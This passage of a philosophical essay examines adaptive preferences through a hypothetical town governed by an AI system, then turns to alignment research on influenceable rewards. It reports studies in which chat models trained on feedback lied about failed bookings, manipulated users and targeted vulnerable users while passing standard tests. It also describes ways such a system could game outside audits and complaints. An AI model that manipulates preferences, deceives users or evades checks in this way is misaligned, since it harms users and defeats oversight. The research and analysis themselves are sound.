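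Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change what a person wants. In one example, Ann is a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice. Singing lessons won't help, so her parents should interest her in painting or sport. Later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains, her husband wants to go to the sea, and they can afford only one trip. Someone who wants both to be satisfied should try to change what one of them wants.

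Zinke describes a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every preference the world doesn't satisfy and creates strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, everyone plugged into the machine will want it to be even. A theory on which only satisfied preferences have value implies that we should plug everyone in, and Zinke expects many people to find this unacceptable.

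Zinke argues that people's preferences about their own preferences may not protect them. Ann may want nobody to interfere with her ambition, but the machine could change this wish first and the ambition afterwards, so that it would never act against a wish she still had. In the same way, residents who objected to the system shaping their wants would be protected only until it had changed the objection.

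Zinke considers a rule of satisfying people's actual preferences first, and changing them only if satisfying them is impossible. This would allow Ann's parents to steer her towards painting and would rule out the machine. But any justification for the rule seems to rely on something like autonomy, which has no natural place in a theory that values only satisfied preferences. The rule would also be risky in the town, because the system decides much of what is possible there. It could abolish the council and then, in line with the rule, help residents stop wanting one.

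The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a similar change in a single life, his own. He is married to Sam, and loves his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove these desires and leave him wanting only things like mindless work and television, but he would be more satisfied over his lifetime. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, has him happily read science all day instead, so that readers can't object to the pill merely because they look down on television. It also stipulates that Arneson would have been very happy without the pill. If satisfaction is all that matters, he should still take it.

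The post argues that if Arneson would rather not take the pill, taking it would be worse for him. It proposes that we have reason to satisfy people's existing preferences, but no reason to create new ones just to satisfy them. One objection is that by refusing the pill, Arneson may be neglecting his future self, who would be glad to have taken it, much as a smoker neglects the older self who will have to live with the damage. The post replies that the smoker's older self will object to the smoking, whereas the self who is glad of the pill will exist only if Arneson takes it, so refusing lets nobody down.

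Arneson was less sure. He thought that if a friend had swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. The post's proposal also has a drawback. It implies that a teacher who awakens a love of music in a pupil does the pupil no good merely by creating a want that the pupil can satisfy. The proposal also gives little guidance about the town's children. They would want company under any government, but it is hard to say which political wishes they would have had.

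The philosopher Dale Dorsey describes Faith, an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the final tests, or she can take a pill that will make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks that taking the pill would be a mistake, although he accepts that she would be equally well off either way. Heathwood defends the opposite view, that changing your desires can be as reasonable as changing the world.

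Heathwood changes the example so that Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about it a little longer, without learning anything new. Hardly anyone would say she must decide quickly, before she changes her mind. Heathwood suspects that people object to the original pill because they dislike mind-altering drugs and think astronauts achieve more than pilots.

This is a good reason to doubt that changing one's own desires is always second best. But Faith herself decides whether to go on thinking, and her own thinking changes her mind. Heathwood's argument is about what is prudent for her to do. It doesn't show that an air force with too many would-be astronauts may secretly give her the pill.

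An AI system rewarded for satisfaction scores could end up doing much the same as that air force. Suppose that reopening the council would raise the town's average score by 0.2 points and take the system 1,000 hours. A stream of friendly messages about how tedious council meetings used to be would raise it by the same amount and take 10 hours. If only the score counts, the messages are the better method, and a system that learns by trial and error would tend to settle on them. Experiments are needed to find out how far existing systems already influence people in this way.

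### Preferences as the target of AI alignment

AI developers face a version of this problem in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

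*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises the dominant approach behind such methods, which it calls "preferentist", and identifies four assumptions in it. The first is that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences. The second is that a rational agent maximises expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The third is that an AI system serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

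Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, so a list of preferences leaves out much of what matters. They also discussed Sen's and Nussbaum's point that preferences adapt to what is available. Developers could align a system with what a person would want if they were better informed, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues considered a partial solution. It works if people are only discovering what they already wanted, but a preference that has adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment is no better informed than the one it replaced. A system that serves the person's current preferences may shift them in undesirable ways, and nobody had a clear account of which shifts are legitimate.

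"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles, as a good assistant or doctor does, instead of aiming to satisfy human preferences. The people affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. A good assistant doesn't make a client easier to please in order to have less work.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that if we judge an AI system only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't tell whether it respects them or has shaped what they want. They build on a mathematical model by Carroll and colleagues in which a person's preferences are part of the situation that the system acts on. An action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the person will judge the result.

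Carroll and colleagues proposed a cautious rule for such cases, which is to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would probably recommend it very often. The rule would be of little use to a system that runs a town's heating.

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of people's wellbeing, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit is that people should endorse what happened when they look back, judging by the preferences they have at the end. But the system may have shaped those preferences too, so a town that had adapted completely would easily meet this condition, as would Arneson after the pill. Kanwal and Tran also want safeguards against manipulation.

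Other work focuses more on long-term effects. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that users may prefer flattery to truth, or quick answers to real understanding, so training on their preferences can work against their wellbeing. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call the reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia" and want developers to consider the effects of months or years of use.

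Developers who look further ahead can still measure the wrong thing. Denton and colleagues describe how recommendation platforms moved from counting clicks to measuring whether users stayed, which often did nothing about problems such as addiction. Staying is a poor sign of wellbeing for the same reason that satisfaction is. People who have adapted to a service will probably keep using it. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because what people prefer may conflict with what is good for them, and cultures differ about what is good. They don't want to replace preferences with one fixed idea of welfare, and they ask developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing and by which values.

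Economists have the same difficulty when they treat people's choices as evidence of welfare. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) warns that an AI system may become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. Ruan would measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, an approach close to Sen's.

Another suggestion is to collect people's reasons as well as their preferences. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a distinction between thin values, which come with little or no justification, and thick ones, which come with enough context for others to assess them. Systems aligned with thin values risk adopting norms that arose from manipulation, addiction or unequal power. A resident who says that the clinic is good because it caught her son's asthma early has given a reason that someone could check,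 which a tick next to "satisfied" doesn't provide. But people can also adapt their reasons, and a system could supply them with plausible ones.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that preferences are the wrong target but doubt that negotiation will produce the right one. If the people negotiating hold harmful values, the procedure could endorse those values. Similarly, residents who had adapted and no longer wanted a say might readily agree to standards that didn't give them one. Kazeev and Phan want developers to train AI systems to be competent and to meet fixed minimum standards of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, while leaving room for different values beyond those standards.

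Kazeev and Phan also warn that a system rewarded for good results instead of approval could learn to lie to people for their own good. Exaggerating how well a treatment works may get patients to take it, so a system rewarded only for improving health would learn to exaggerate. They would therefore make honesty a limit that no benefit can override. In the town, an honest system could not let residents wrongly believe that their forum affected the budget, even if the truth lowered its satisfaction scores. But they would still let the system choose what to emphasise and when, as an honest doctor does, and it could use that freedom to change what people want without telling them anything false.

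## Which adaptations are sensible, and how could one tell?

Children who want to fly like birds eventually stop wanting to, and nobody thinks this makes them worse off. If adapting were bad in itself, almost everyone's satisfaction would be suspect, including that of people who govern themselves. So anyone who wants to discount the town residents' contentment needs a way to tell harmful adaptations from sensible ones.

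### The case for wanting less

The oldest defence of adaptation comes from the Stoics. Epictetus, a former slave, warned that people who want things outside their control set themselves up for disappointment. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* adds that hopeless wants make people anxious, because the outcome depends on luck or on somebody else, and that wanting can be unpleasant in itself, like an itch. Chasing what they can't have also takes time from things they could have. Someone who manages to stop wanting what they can't have avoids these harms.

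Breakey calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the period when the Stoics and Epicureans first taught it. A man who burns his old photographs after a break-up and makes himself leave the house is also shaping what he wants, though less thoroughly than a Stoic would. Elster accepted that deliberate character planning can be autonomous, but thought most people adapt without meaning to. Breakey replies that most real cases lie in between, and sees no reason why telling yourself to get over something shouldn't count.

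Breakey thinks critics confuse this kind of adaptation with four other changes. Residents who lost the town council might go through any of the five.

| Change | What a resident might say |
|---|---|
| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting a say only frustrated me, so I let it go." |
| Resignation | "I'd still like a say, but what I want never makes any difference." |
| Moral condemnation | "I'd still like a say, but it's wrong of me to want one." |
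| Sour grapes | "Councils are a waste of time for everybody." |
| Habitual scorn | "I can't stand councils." (She would take a seat tomorrow.) |

Breakey argues that most of Sen's and Nussbaum's examples are really cases of resignation or moral teaching. Vasanti hated her husband's violence and put up with it. This reading fits her, but it fits the village women less well, since they apparently hadn't been angry about their water. The distinction is also hard to use in practice, because a survey with a single question about satisfaction can't separate the five kinds of response. A resigned resident might give the same answer as one who has happily moved on.

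Epictetus also defended wanting less as a way to be free. He held that anyone who can give you what you want, or take it away, is your master, so a free person wants nothing that depends on others. This argument fits the town badly, because the system provides the warm flats and prompt appointments and could withdraw them. A resident who had stopped caring about comfort would be free of the system's hold on her, but one who gave up on the council and came to care more about her flat has become more dependent on the system. The Stoics therefore offer better support for people who are content with very little than for people who are content with whatever a manager supplies.

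### Keeping a preference with open eyes

Bruckner, who later replied to Colburn, defended adaptive preferences in a 2009 article. According to Breakey, Bruckner thought that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now an adult, free of them, and loves the game. Taking tennis away would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

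Most people care about being happy, so Breakey expects them to endorse most adaptations that made them happier. The exceptions are adaptations that rest on a mistake. Epictetus observed that men flattered girls from the age of fourteen, and the girls then placed all their hopes in their looks. The girls were adapting to what seemed the best route to happiness, without knowing how briefly it would last or what else they could do. Endorsement by someone who doesn't know her alternatives is therefore weak evidence that an adaptation is sensible. Bruckner conceded that some kinds of reflection are too shallow to count and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, but did not settle how much reflection is enough.

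A more serious problem is that people's endorsement of their preferences can adapt too. Pettigrew imagines a gay man in a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women because the community abhors the alternative. He may then come to prefer having that preference, and to approve of this second preference too. If asked to reflect, he would endorse his preferences at every level. He could be at peace with himself, or the community's pressure could have shaped his endorsement as well, and his answers alone can't show which.

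Breakey argues that an adapted preference gives a person good reasons for choices in her own life but few for choices in anyone else's. A woman in an illiberal society may sensibly decide that a career is not for her. If she concludes that careers are wrong for all women, including her daughters, her preference has become sour grapes. In the town, a resident who has stopped wanting a say has a good reason not to attend meetings, but her endorsement, even if sound, gives nobody a reason to keep the council closed to her neighbours or her children.

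### Assuming what needs proving

Disabled people often report that they are happy with their lives, and other people often put this down to adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that this reasoning is circular. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive only if it is for something worse, so calling disabled people's satisfaction adaptive assumes that disability makes life worse, which is what they dispute. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, reports that Barnes also objects that the same reasoning could be used to dismiss anyone. A bigot could say that gay people only think they are happy because they have adapted to being gay.

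*Precis of The Minority Body* summarises Barnes's own position that physical disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse. On this view, disability could still make some people's lives worse and often cause some harm. Barnes also considers it unjust to dismiss what disabled people report about their own lives. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, which happens when prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than they should. The speaker then loses some standing as someone who knows things.

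Marsh is sympathetic to these arguments but thinks they prove less than they seem to. People who doubt disabled people's testimony can answer that they use the idea of adaptation only where they think something really is worse, so a bigot's misuse of the idea doesn't undermine their own use of it. Few people accept every minority's account of its own wellbeing. Many would doubt, for example, a hermit who said that having no capacity for friendship was just another way of being, though it is surprisingly hard to give an argument that would persuade the hermit.

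Trusting disabled people also means trusting those who are unhappy about their disabilities. Marsh quotes the philosopher Eric Steinhart, who considers his own disabilities natural evils that would remain even if all stigma disappeared. In a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 58% did not want resuscitation if their hearts stopped, although the survey's title described a "happy majority". In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither of the two usual accounts of adaptive preferences, based on autonomy and wellbeing respectively, would support a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their lives.

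Marsh's most useful step is to ask what a person is claiming. Someone who has been deaf from birth knows whether she likes her life and values being deaf. She is less well placed to know that she would have been no happier if she could hear, because she has never been able to, and she can't speak from experience about how deaf people fare in general. The same limits apply to everybody. Marsh feels confident that life as a philosopher in Minnesota is happier than life as a lawyer in Australia would have been, but doubts that this counts as knowledge.

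In the town, the corresponding claims would be "I like living here", "I'd be no better off in a place that governed itself" and "people here do as well as people who govern themselves". Residents can speak with authority about the first. The survey didn't cover the other two, and the argument from contentment depends on both.

Barnes's charge of circularity also applies to critics of the town. They can't call the residents' satisfaction adaptive because AI rule is bad for people and then cite that adaptation as proof that AI rule is bad for people. They need evidence that doesn't depend on disliking the arrangement. But Barnes's defence of disabled people only partly applies here. According to Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Barnes trusts preferences that come from facts about who a person is, such as their sex, sexuality or disability, and distrusts those that come from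 social wrongs. Living under the system is a social arrangement rather than a fact about who the residents are, but whether it is a wrong is part of what the critics have to show.

Critics should also apply their doubts to themselves. Marsh argues that if adaptation hides from disabled people how badly off they are, the same psychology affects everyone else, and their satisfaction should be equally suspect. A visitor from the quarrelsome self-governing city has presumably adapted to its potholes and to having one vote among half a million.

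### What people are owed

Begon offers a way to discount a preference without insulting the person who holds it. A preference can be a bad guide to what is good for someone or to what they are entitled to. The preference of a kidnap victim who has grown fond of her captor is a bad guide to both. The fox's preference is a bad guide only to its own good, since it would be better off wanting the grapes and getting them but isn't entitled to any. The preferences of the widows at Singur may have been a bad guide only to what they were entitled to. A woman who gave her food to her children, perhaps partly because they would look after her in old age, could have been making the best choice she had. Her acceptance of hunger would still be no reason to give her less food or health care than a widower who complained.

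Begon argues that a preference should inform what people are entitled to only if the person has had the opportunity they reject. A monk who gave up a comfortable life and a woman in a patriarchal society who never had one may be equally content with bare rooms, but on this view only the monk's preference counts, because he knew what he was turning down. This test avoids a circularity in Nussbaum's account, in which people help to decide which capabilities matter, but their preferences count as reliable only if they already value those capabilities. Begon requires only that people have had a capability, and they are then free to reject it.

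The test is awkward for anyone whose condition rules out an opportunity altogether, because their contentment would not count as evidence about what others are owed. Begon thinks few disabilities do this once society stops adding obstacles. A deaf-blind writer whom Barnes quotes describes a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life", so being able to use one's senses needn't mean using all five. But severe paralysis or chronic pain may remove a central capability. Begon says that discounting someone's contentment for this reason would not be a criticism of their judgement about their own life.

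On this view, a resident could be right to stop longing for the council, but her contentment would still be no evidence of whether the town owes its people a vote.

### Bargaining within constraints

In *Minds of Their Own*, Narayan (2002) argues that women in other cultures are rarely either forced into traditional practices or brainwashed into loving them, though outsiders tend to imagine that they are one or the other. She calls these two figures the "prisoner of patriarchy" and the "dupe of patriarchy". Among her examples are Pirzada women, who wear the burqa. They complain that it makes them faint in the heat and trip into drains, and joke that they look like water buffaloes in it. They know that seclusion has deprived them of education, and call themselves "frogs in a well". But they also value it as part of who they are and care about their elders' approval. Some find the burqa useful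 for going to the cinema without their husbands knowing.

Narayan describes such choices as bargains. The women choose a bundle of things they want and things they don't, which they lack the power to separate. This differs from an adaptive preference. Pettigrew notes that if the gay man merely preferred staying in his community with a wife to exile with a boyfriend, he would be choosing between two bundles, and his preferences would not have adapted.

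Much of the town's 92% could be satisfaction with a bundle of this kind. A resident might prefer a warm flat and a good clinic without a vote to a cold flat and a waiting list with one, and still want the vote as much as ever. She could not report this in her answer to the survey question. Asking residents which parts of the arrangement they would drop if they could keep the rest would produce very different results, without anyone having to question their judgement.

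The town's residents may see their bargain less clearly than the Pirzada women see theirs. Narayan observes that people are often realistic about blatant oppression, whereas subtler pressure may not seem like oppression at all. She knew many women in India who were pressured to accept arranged marriages, and thinks some of those who gave in had a clear idea of what they were agreeing to. A system that keeps everyone warm and is never harsh gives people much less reason to notice what they have traded away.

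Narayan also sets a deliberately low standard for when the state must respect a choice. The person need only be an adult with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment who was not literally coerced, even if only one option was morally acceptable to her. Narayan's central reason is that women want different things from practices such as veiling and strike different bargains over them, and the state should respect those differences. Force itself also does harm. Police who tear off veils in the name of freedom are as frightening as police who impose them, and Narayan asks readers to imagine officers chasing women who wear make-up and making them scrub their faces. By this standard, nobody should force the town's residents to move away or sit on a council. But the standard only limits the use of force, and meeting it doesn't show that the arrangement is good. Narayan also supports widening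 women's options through education, jobs and legal rights.

The philosopher Serene Khader goes further and rejects the idea that oppressed people's preferences are less their own. Khader (2009) argued that treating adaptive preferences as non-autonomous picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader warns that if oppression makes people less autonomous, others are allowed to override their wishes, because philosophers normally use autonomy to decide whose choices deserve respect.

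Khader gives the example of a teenage girl who leaves school to marry because there are no decent jobs for girls who finish, while marriage offers some security. A reformer who thinks she lacks self-esteem will try to raise her ambitions. Asking her may show that she has plenty of ambition but no job to aim for. Stopping the marriage without offering an alternative could leave her destitute.

For Khader, a preference that looks adaptive is a reason to start a conversation. Her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, defines an adaptive preference by three features, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that are bad for flourishing, and we believe she might change it if she examined it and had better conditions. The last feature is a prediction about a particular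 person, and outsiders can test it only by talking to her and improving her conditions.

The book also lists mistakes that outsiders make. They mistake a choice among bad options for a wholehearted preference, overlook trade-offs between one good and another, and assume that an unfamiliar way of life is a deprived one. A woman who risks HIV to avoid angering her husband, for example, may be protecting her income and physical safety, and isn't necessarily indifferent to her health.

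The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised two good objections. If there is nothing wrong with a woman's preference and she is only choosing among bad options, it is unclear why we should call the preference adaptive. Khader also seems to infer that oppressed people are autonomous because it would be harmful to treat them otherwise, which doesn't follow. The second objection is especially important in the case of the town. Suppose the system really has been quietly shaping what residents want. It would still be wrong to ignore them, but that wouldn't make their wants independent of the system.

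Khader also admits that some people may still prefer a life without basic flourishing after the deliberation, and that these are hard cases for the theory.

### Trying the tests on the town

Taken together, these authors' arguments suggest five tests of whether someone's contentment reflects a sensible adaptation. The tests are easiest to understand by comparing two versions of the town, each with 92% of its residents satisfied. In one, the residents are returners, who spent two years in the self-governing city as young adults, attended its council meetings, and then chose to come home. In the other, the residents are stayers, who were born after the council closed, have never lived anywhere else, and know other places only from the news and films that the system selects.

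One test, which Bruckner's standard and Colburn's account of covert influence both call for, is whether people stay content after learning how their contentment arose. Outside researchers could pick 1,000 residents at random, tell half of them when and why the council closed and what messages the system had sent them about it, and tell the other half nothing. If 92% of the uninformed residents but only 70% of the informed ones were satisfied, then about a quarter of the contentment depended on not knowing this history.

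The returners should be fairly steady, because they can also explain their preference by their memories of the city's meetings. Many stayers might be unmoved too, but that would be weaker evidence. Khader points out that everyone is socialised, boys as much as girls, so learning that your upbringing gave you a want is not in itself a reason to drop it. Stayers also have nothing to compare the want with.

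If the system wrote the explanation itself, it could pass this test without lying. It could tell residents that it closed the council because hardly anyone came, and leave out that it had moved the meetings to working hours.

The test closest to Begon's is whether people have experienced real alternatives, and the two towns differ most on it. The returners have had the opportunity they reject. The stayers have not, so their contentment, like that of Nussbaum's village women before the water programme, might or might not survive a change.

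But the returners' satisfaction is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose 1,000 young people left for the city, 600 of them liked it and stayed, and 400 came home. Nearly all of the 400 will be satisfied with the town, since that is why they came back, and a survey of the town will miss the 600 who stayed in the city. Anyone using this test has to count the people who didn't return. A short visit can also mislead, because a fortnight in a strange city mostly shows people that they miss home.

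A system that chose the alternatives could easily spoil the test. It could send young people to the worst-run city in the region, or reopen the town council for a month without a budget. Residents who voted to close the council again would have learned only that a council that can't spend anything is dull.

The Stoics' students chose their training knowing what it would do to them, which suggests asking whether people would have endorsed a change before it happened. This test is more demanding than Kanwal and Tran's condition, which relies on people's verdict afterwards. A returner could write, on the day she leaves the city, "I'll probably stop following politics, and I don't mind." If she does later stop, she will have agreed to it beforehand. The stayers have no earlier view, and any view their parents had was about the parents' own lives.

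An adaptation that fails this test may still be good. Pettigrew's activist prized doing things alone and would probably have refused, at the outset, to become a man who loves working in a group, but he may well be better off for the change. So a failure is a reason to look more closely. Passing is fairly strong evidence that the adaptation was sensible, provided that the person was asked early enough. Like the machine in Zinke's example, a system could gradually wear down a resident's objection to being influenced, and only then ask whether she would like to be.

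Independent measures of health, skill and opportunity give evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Doctors could check how many cancers the clinic misses. Examiners could test whether residents can read a budget or chair a meeting, and researchers could count the jobs elsewhere that residents would qualify for. Those who stayed might be healthier than people in the city but unable to read a budget. This would show that they had never been in a position to do anything but leave the budget to the system, not that they were unhappy to do so.

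Barnes and Khader give reasons for caution here, because any such measure contains a view about what matters, and a low score may reflect difference rather than deprivation. Examiners should respond to a low score by asking residents about it. Passivity is another sign to look for. Breakey suggests that people who can't adapt fall into learned helplessness, where they stop trying because nothing they do has ever helped, and that control over some parts of one's life may therefore be a need and not just a want. If residents had given up even on small problems they could easily fix, that would count against the town, whatever they answered on the survey. But since the system runs the schools and clinics, it could decide which illnesses anyone looks for and what counts as a skill.

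The last test is whether people can complain and leave without much difficulty or loss. Both towns may let residents leave, but leaving is harder for some than for others. A returner has friends in the city and has lived there before. A stayer may have no contacts, a medical record that no other hospital can read, and qualifications that no other employer recognises. If few stayers leave, it may be because they like the town or because leaving is too hard.

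Complaining is useless if nobody takes the complaint seriously. Fricker argues in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* that citizens are not free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment, and that prejudiced complaints panels can deny a group that hearing. The town's system could have the same effect without being prejudiced. It could answer every complaint politely and change nothing until people gave up, and complaints would fall as they would if the problems had been solved. Or it could give each complainer a slightly better flat, which would end the complaint but leave the problem for everyone else.

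### What an outside check would need

If the system can influence the result of each test, all five results could look good in a badly run town, and passing all five would be hardly better evidence than passing one. Someone independent would have to run the tests.

| Test | What outsiders would need |
|---|---|
| Learning how the preference arose | The system's complete record of decisions and messages, and people to explain it whom the system neither chose nor paid |
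| Experience of alternatives | Long stays in places the system didn't select, or a trial council with real money, and a count of those who never came back |
| Endorsement beforehand | Dated statements in residents' own words, stored where the system can't edit them |
| Independent measures | Visiting doctors and examiners who choose their own sample, and who ask residents which measures matter |
| Complaint and exit | A complaints body with its own funds and the power to order changes, and medical records and qualifications that other towns accept |

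The complete record may be the hardest of these to use, because a system that talks to every resident every day would produce far more messages than people could read. Outsiders would probably need their own AI systems to search it, and would have to know that those systems were independent of the town's.

The outsiders' assumptions would also need checking. Inspectors from the self-governing city might fail the town for lacking whatever they are used to, and Barnes has the same worry about people who judge disabled lives from outside. Khader's approach suggests involving residents in designing the tests and asking them what the inspectors have misunderstood. Residents might say, for example, that the inspectors overestimate how many people in the city read its budget.

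If the returners passed, their contentment would be good evidence that the town suits them. It would be weaker evidence about the 600 who stayed away, and it wouldn't decide what the town owes its citizens. The stayers' contentment would be untested, though not necessarily false. Nobody would be entitled to override it, but they should have the chance to spend two years elsewhere, with a guaranteed flat when they come back. Marsh suggests weighing the risks when we are unsure whether to believe people, and here neither mistake would do much harm. If the stayers are right about their lives, they lose nothing from the offer, and if they are wrong, it may be the only way to find out.

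These checks all rely on there being somewhere outside the system. If one system governed every town, there would be no outside city where residents could try living and no independent doctors to invite. Old records and dated statements would still help for a while, but only with people who were adults before the change.

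## Do AI systems already change what people are satisfied with?

Developers often train AI systems on approval. When a user presses thumbs up, clicks on a video or prefers one answer to another, training makes whatever earned that response more likely. The system can earn approval in either of the two ways Zinke described, by giving people what they want or by getting them to want what it gives them, and both look the same in the ratings.

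Suppose an AI system plans two evenings for a woman who loves live music, and she rates each evening out of 10. She would give a concert a 6, because only bad seats are left, and television quiz shows a 3. But after one evening of quiz shows, with a few remarks about how clever her guesses are, she is hooked. The next day she would give quiz shows a 10 and a concert a 2.

| First evening | Second evening | Ratings she gives | Total | Total by her original tastes |
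|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | Concert | 6 + 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Concert | Quiz show | 6 + 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Quiz show | Concert | 3 + 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Quiz show | Quiz show | 3 + 10 | 13 | 6 |

A system that maximises her total rating will choose two quiz evenings, which is the worst plan by her original tastes. She rates the first evening poorly, but it changes what she likes enough that her rating of the second makes up for it. A system that planned only one evening ahead would book the concert both times.

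The total doesn't show whether she came to like quiz shows because she discovered something she enjoys or because of the flattery.

### Rewards that a system can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually describe a task by its possible situations, the actions available in each, and a fixed reward for what an action brings about. Carroll and colleagues let the reward also depend on the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward for going from situation *s* to situation *s′* by action *a* is then *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and the same action can change θ.

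In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores each showing at −100. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each further showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals depend on whether his original or his changed preferences are used.

| Showings | Scored by Bob at each moment | Scored by Bob as he ends up | Scored by Bob as he started |
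|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 | −300 |

If Bob scores each showing as it happens, turning him into a conspiracy theorist gives the AI a higher total score from the third showing. Carroll and colleagues compare this to recommendation systems, which collect clicks that reflect users' preferences at that moment. If only Bob's final opinion counts, the AI gets a higher score at once. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people judge an answer after reading it. An answer can then score well by winning the reader over, for example by flattering them or leaving things out.

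Scoring everything by Bob's original wishes would protect him in this case. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he started using the system, it would try to keep him one, and would lead him back if he began to have doubts. In another example, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates being a poet, but the assistant keeps pushing him to carry on because of a wish he no longer has.

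Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives, including the cautious rule that Kanwal and Tran later criticised. Every one either rewarded influence that people might not want or ruled out almost any action. They also noted that the same numbers can describe a welcome change. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, Bob's table describes good teaching. So we can't always tell from the scores alone which influence is legitimate. Nussbaum similarly doubted that a purely formal test could distinguish good videos from bad ones.

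Some researchers have suggested preventing unwanted influence by making systems plan less far ahead, which would work for the quiz shows. Carroll and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a system that plans far enough ahead will always change the person if the average score afterwards is higher than the best it could get without the change. This is because the higher scores eventually make up for any points lost while changing the person. But clickbait gets more clicks today and loses users' trust later, and a system that plans less far ahead won't take that loss into account.

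### Training on simulated users

This mathematics describes an ideal optimiser. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what ordinary training would produce. They took a small chat model from Meta that already behaved safely in almost all their scenarios and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models.

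In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to discourage the user from travelling, for example by asking whether they were sure about New York in this weather. A traveller who was persuaded to give up the trip would resemble Elster's fox, except that the excuse came from the model that had failed to make the booking.

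In another scenario, people told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage users who rewarded encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users. It learned to recognise them from background notes implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and gave everyone else sensible advice. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a better than one in three chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

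The retrained models often scored normally on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing in safety training improved their scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, though it sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

However, Williams and colleagues programmed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and argued only that small minorities of real users might do the same. The experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but not how often real products manipulate people.

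### What Claude users approve of

The largest study of real users is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the researchers worked at Anthropic when the study came out, and the other two wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit.

They were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might wrongly convince this person that the forest is degraded scrub. It might give accurate facts but pressure them into ranking the local economy above nature,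 even though they care more about nature. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

Under this definition, a prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values is not disempowered. A resident of the town who understood the system and lived by her own values would not be disempowered either, even without a vote. The study therefore bears more on Elster's question about where people's wants come from than on Sen's and Nussbaum's question about what people are able to do.

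Researchers usually can't tell what someone's real values are from a single conversation. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly looked for signs that a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. They counted distortion as having happened only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential for distortion in the rest, from none to severe. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's.

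Severe potential was rare, as the table shows. The actual cases come from the same week, and the approval figures come from a separate sample that users had rated.

| What was distorted | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Approval where there was potential | Approval where it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
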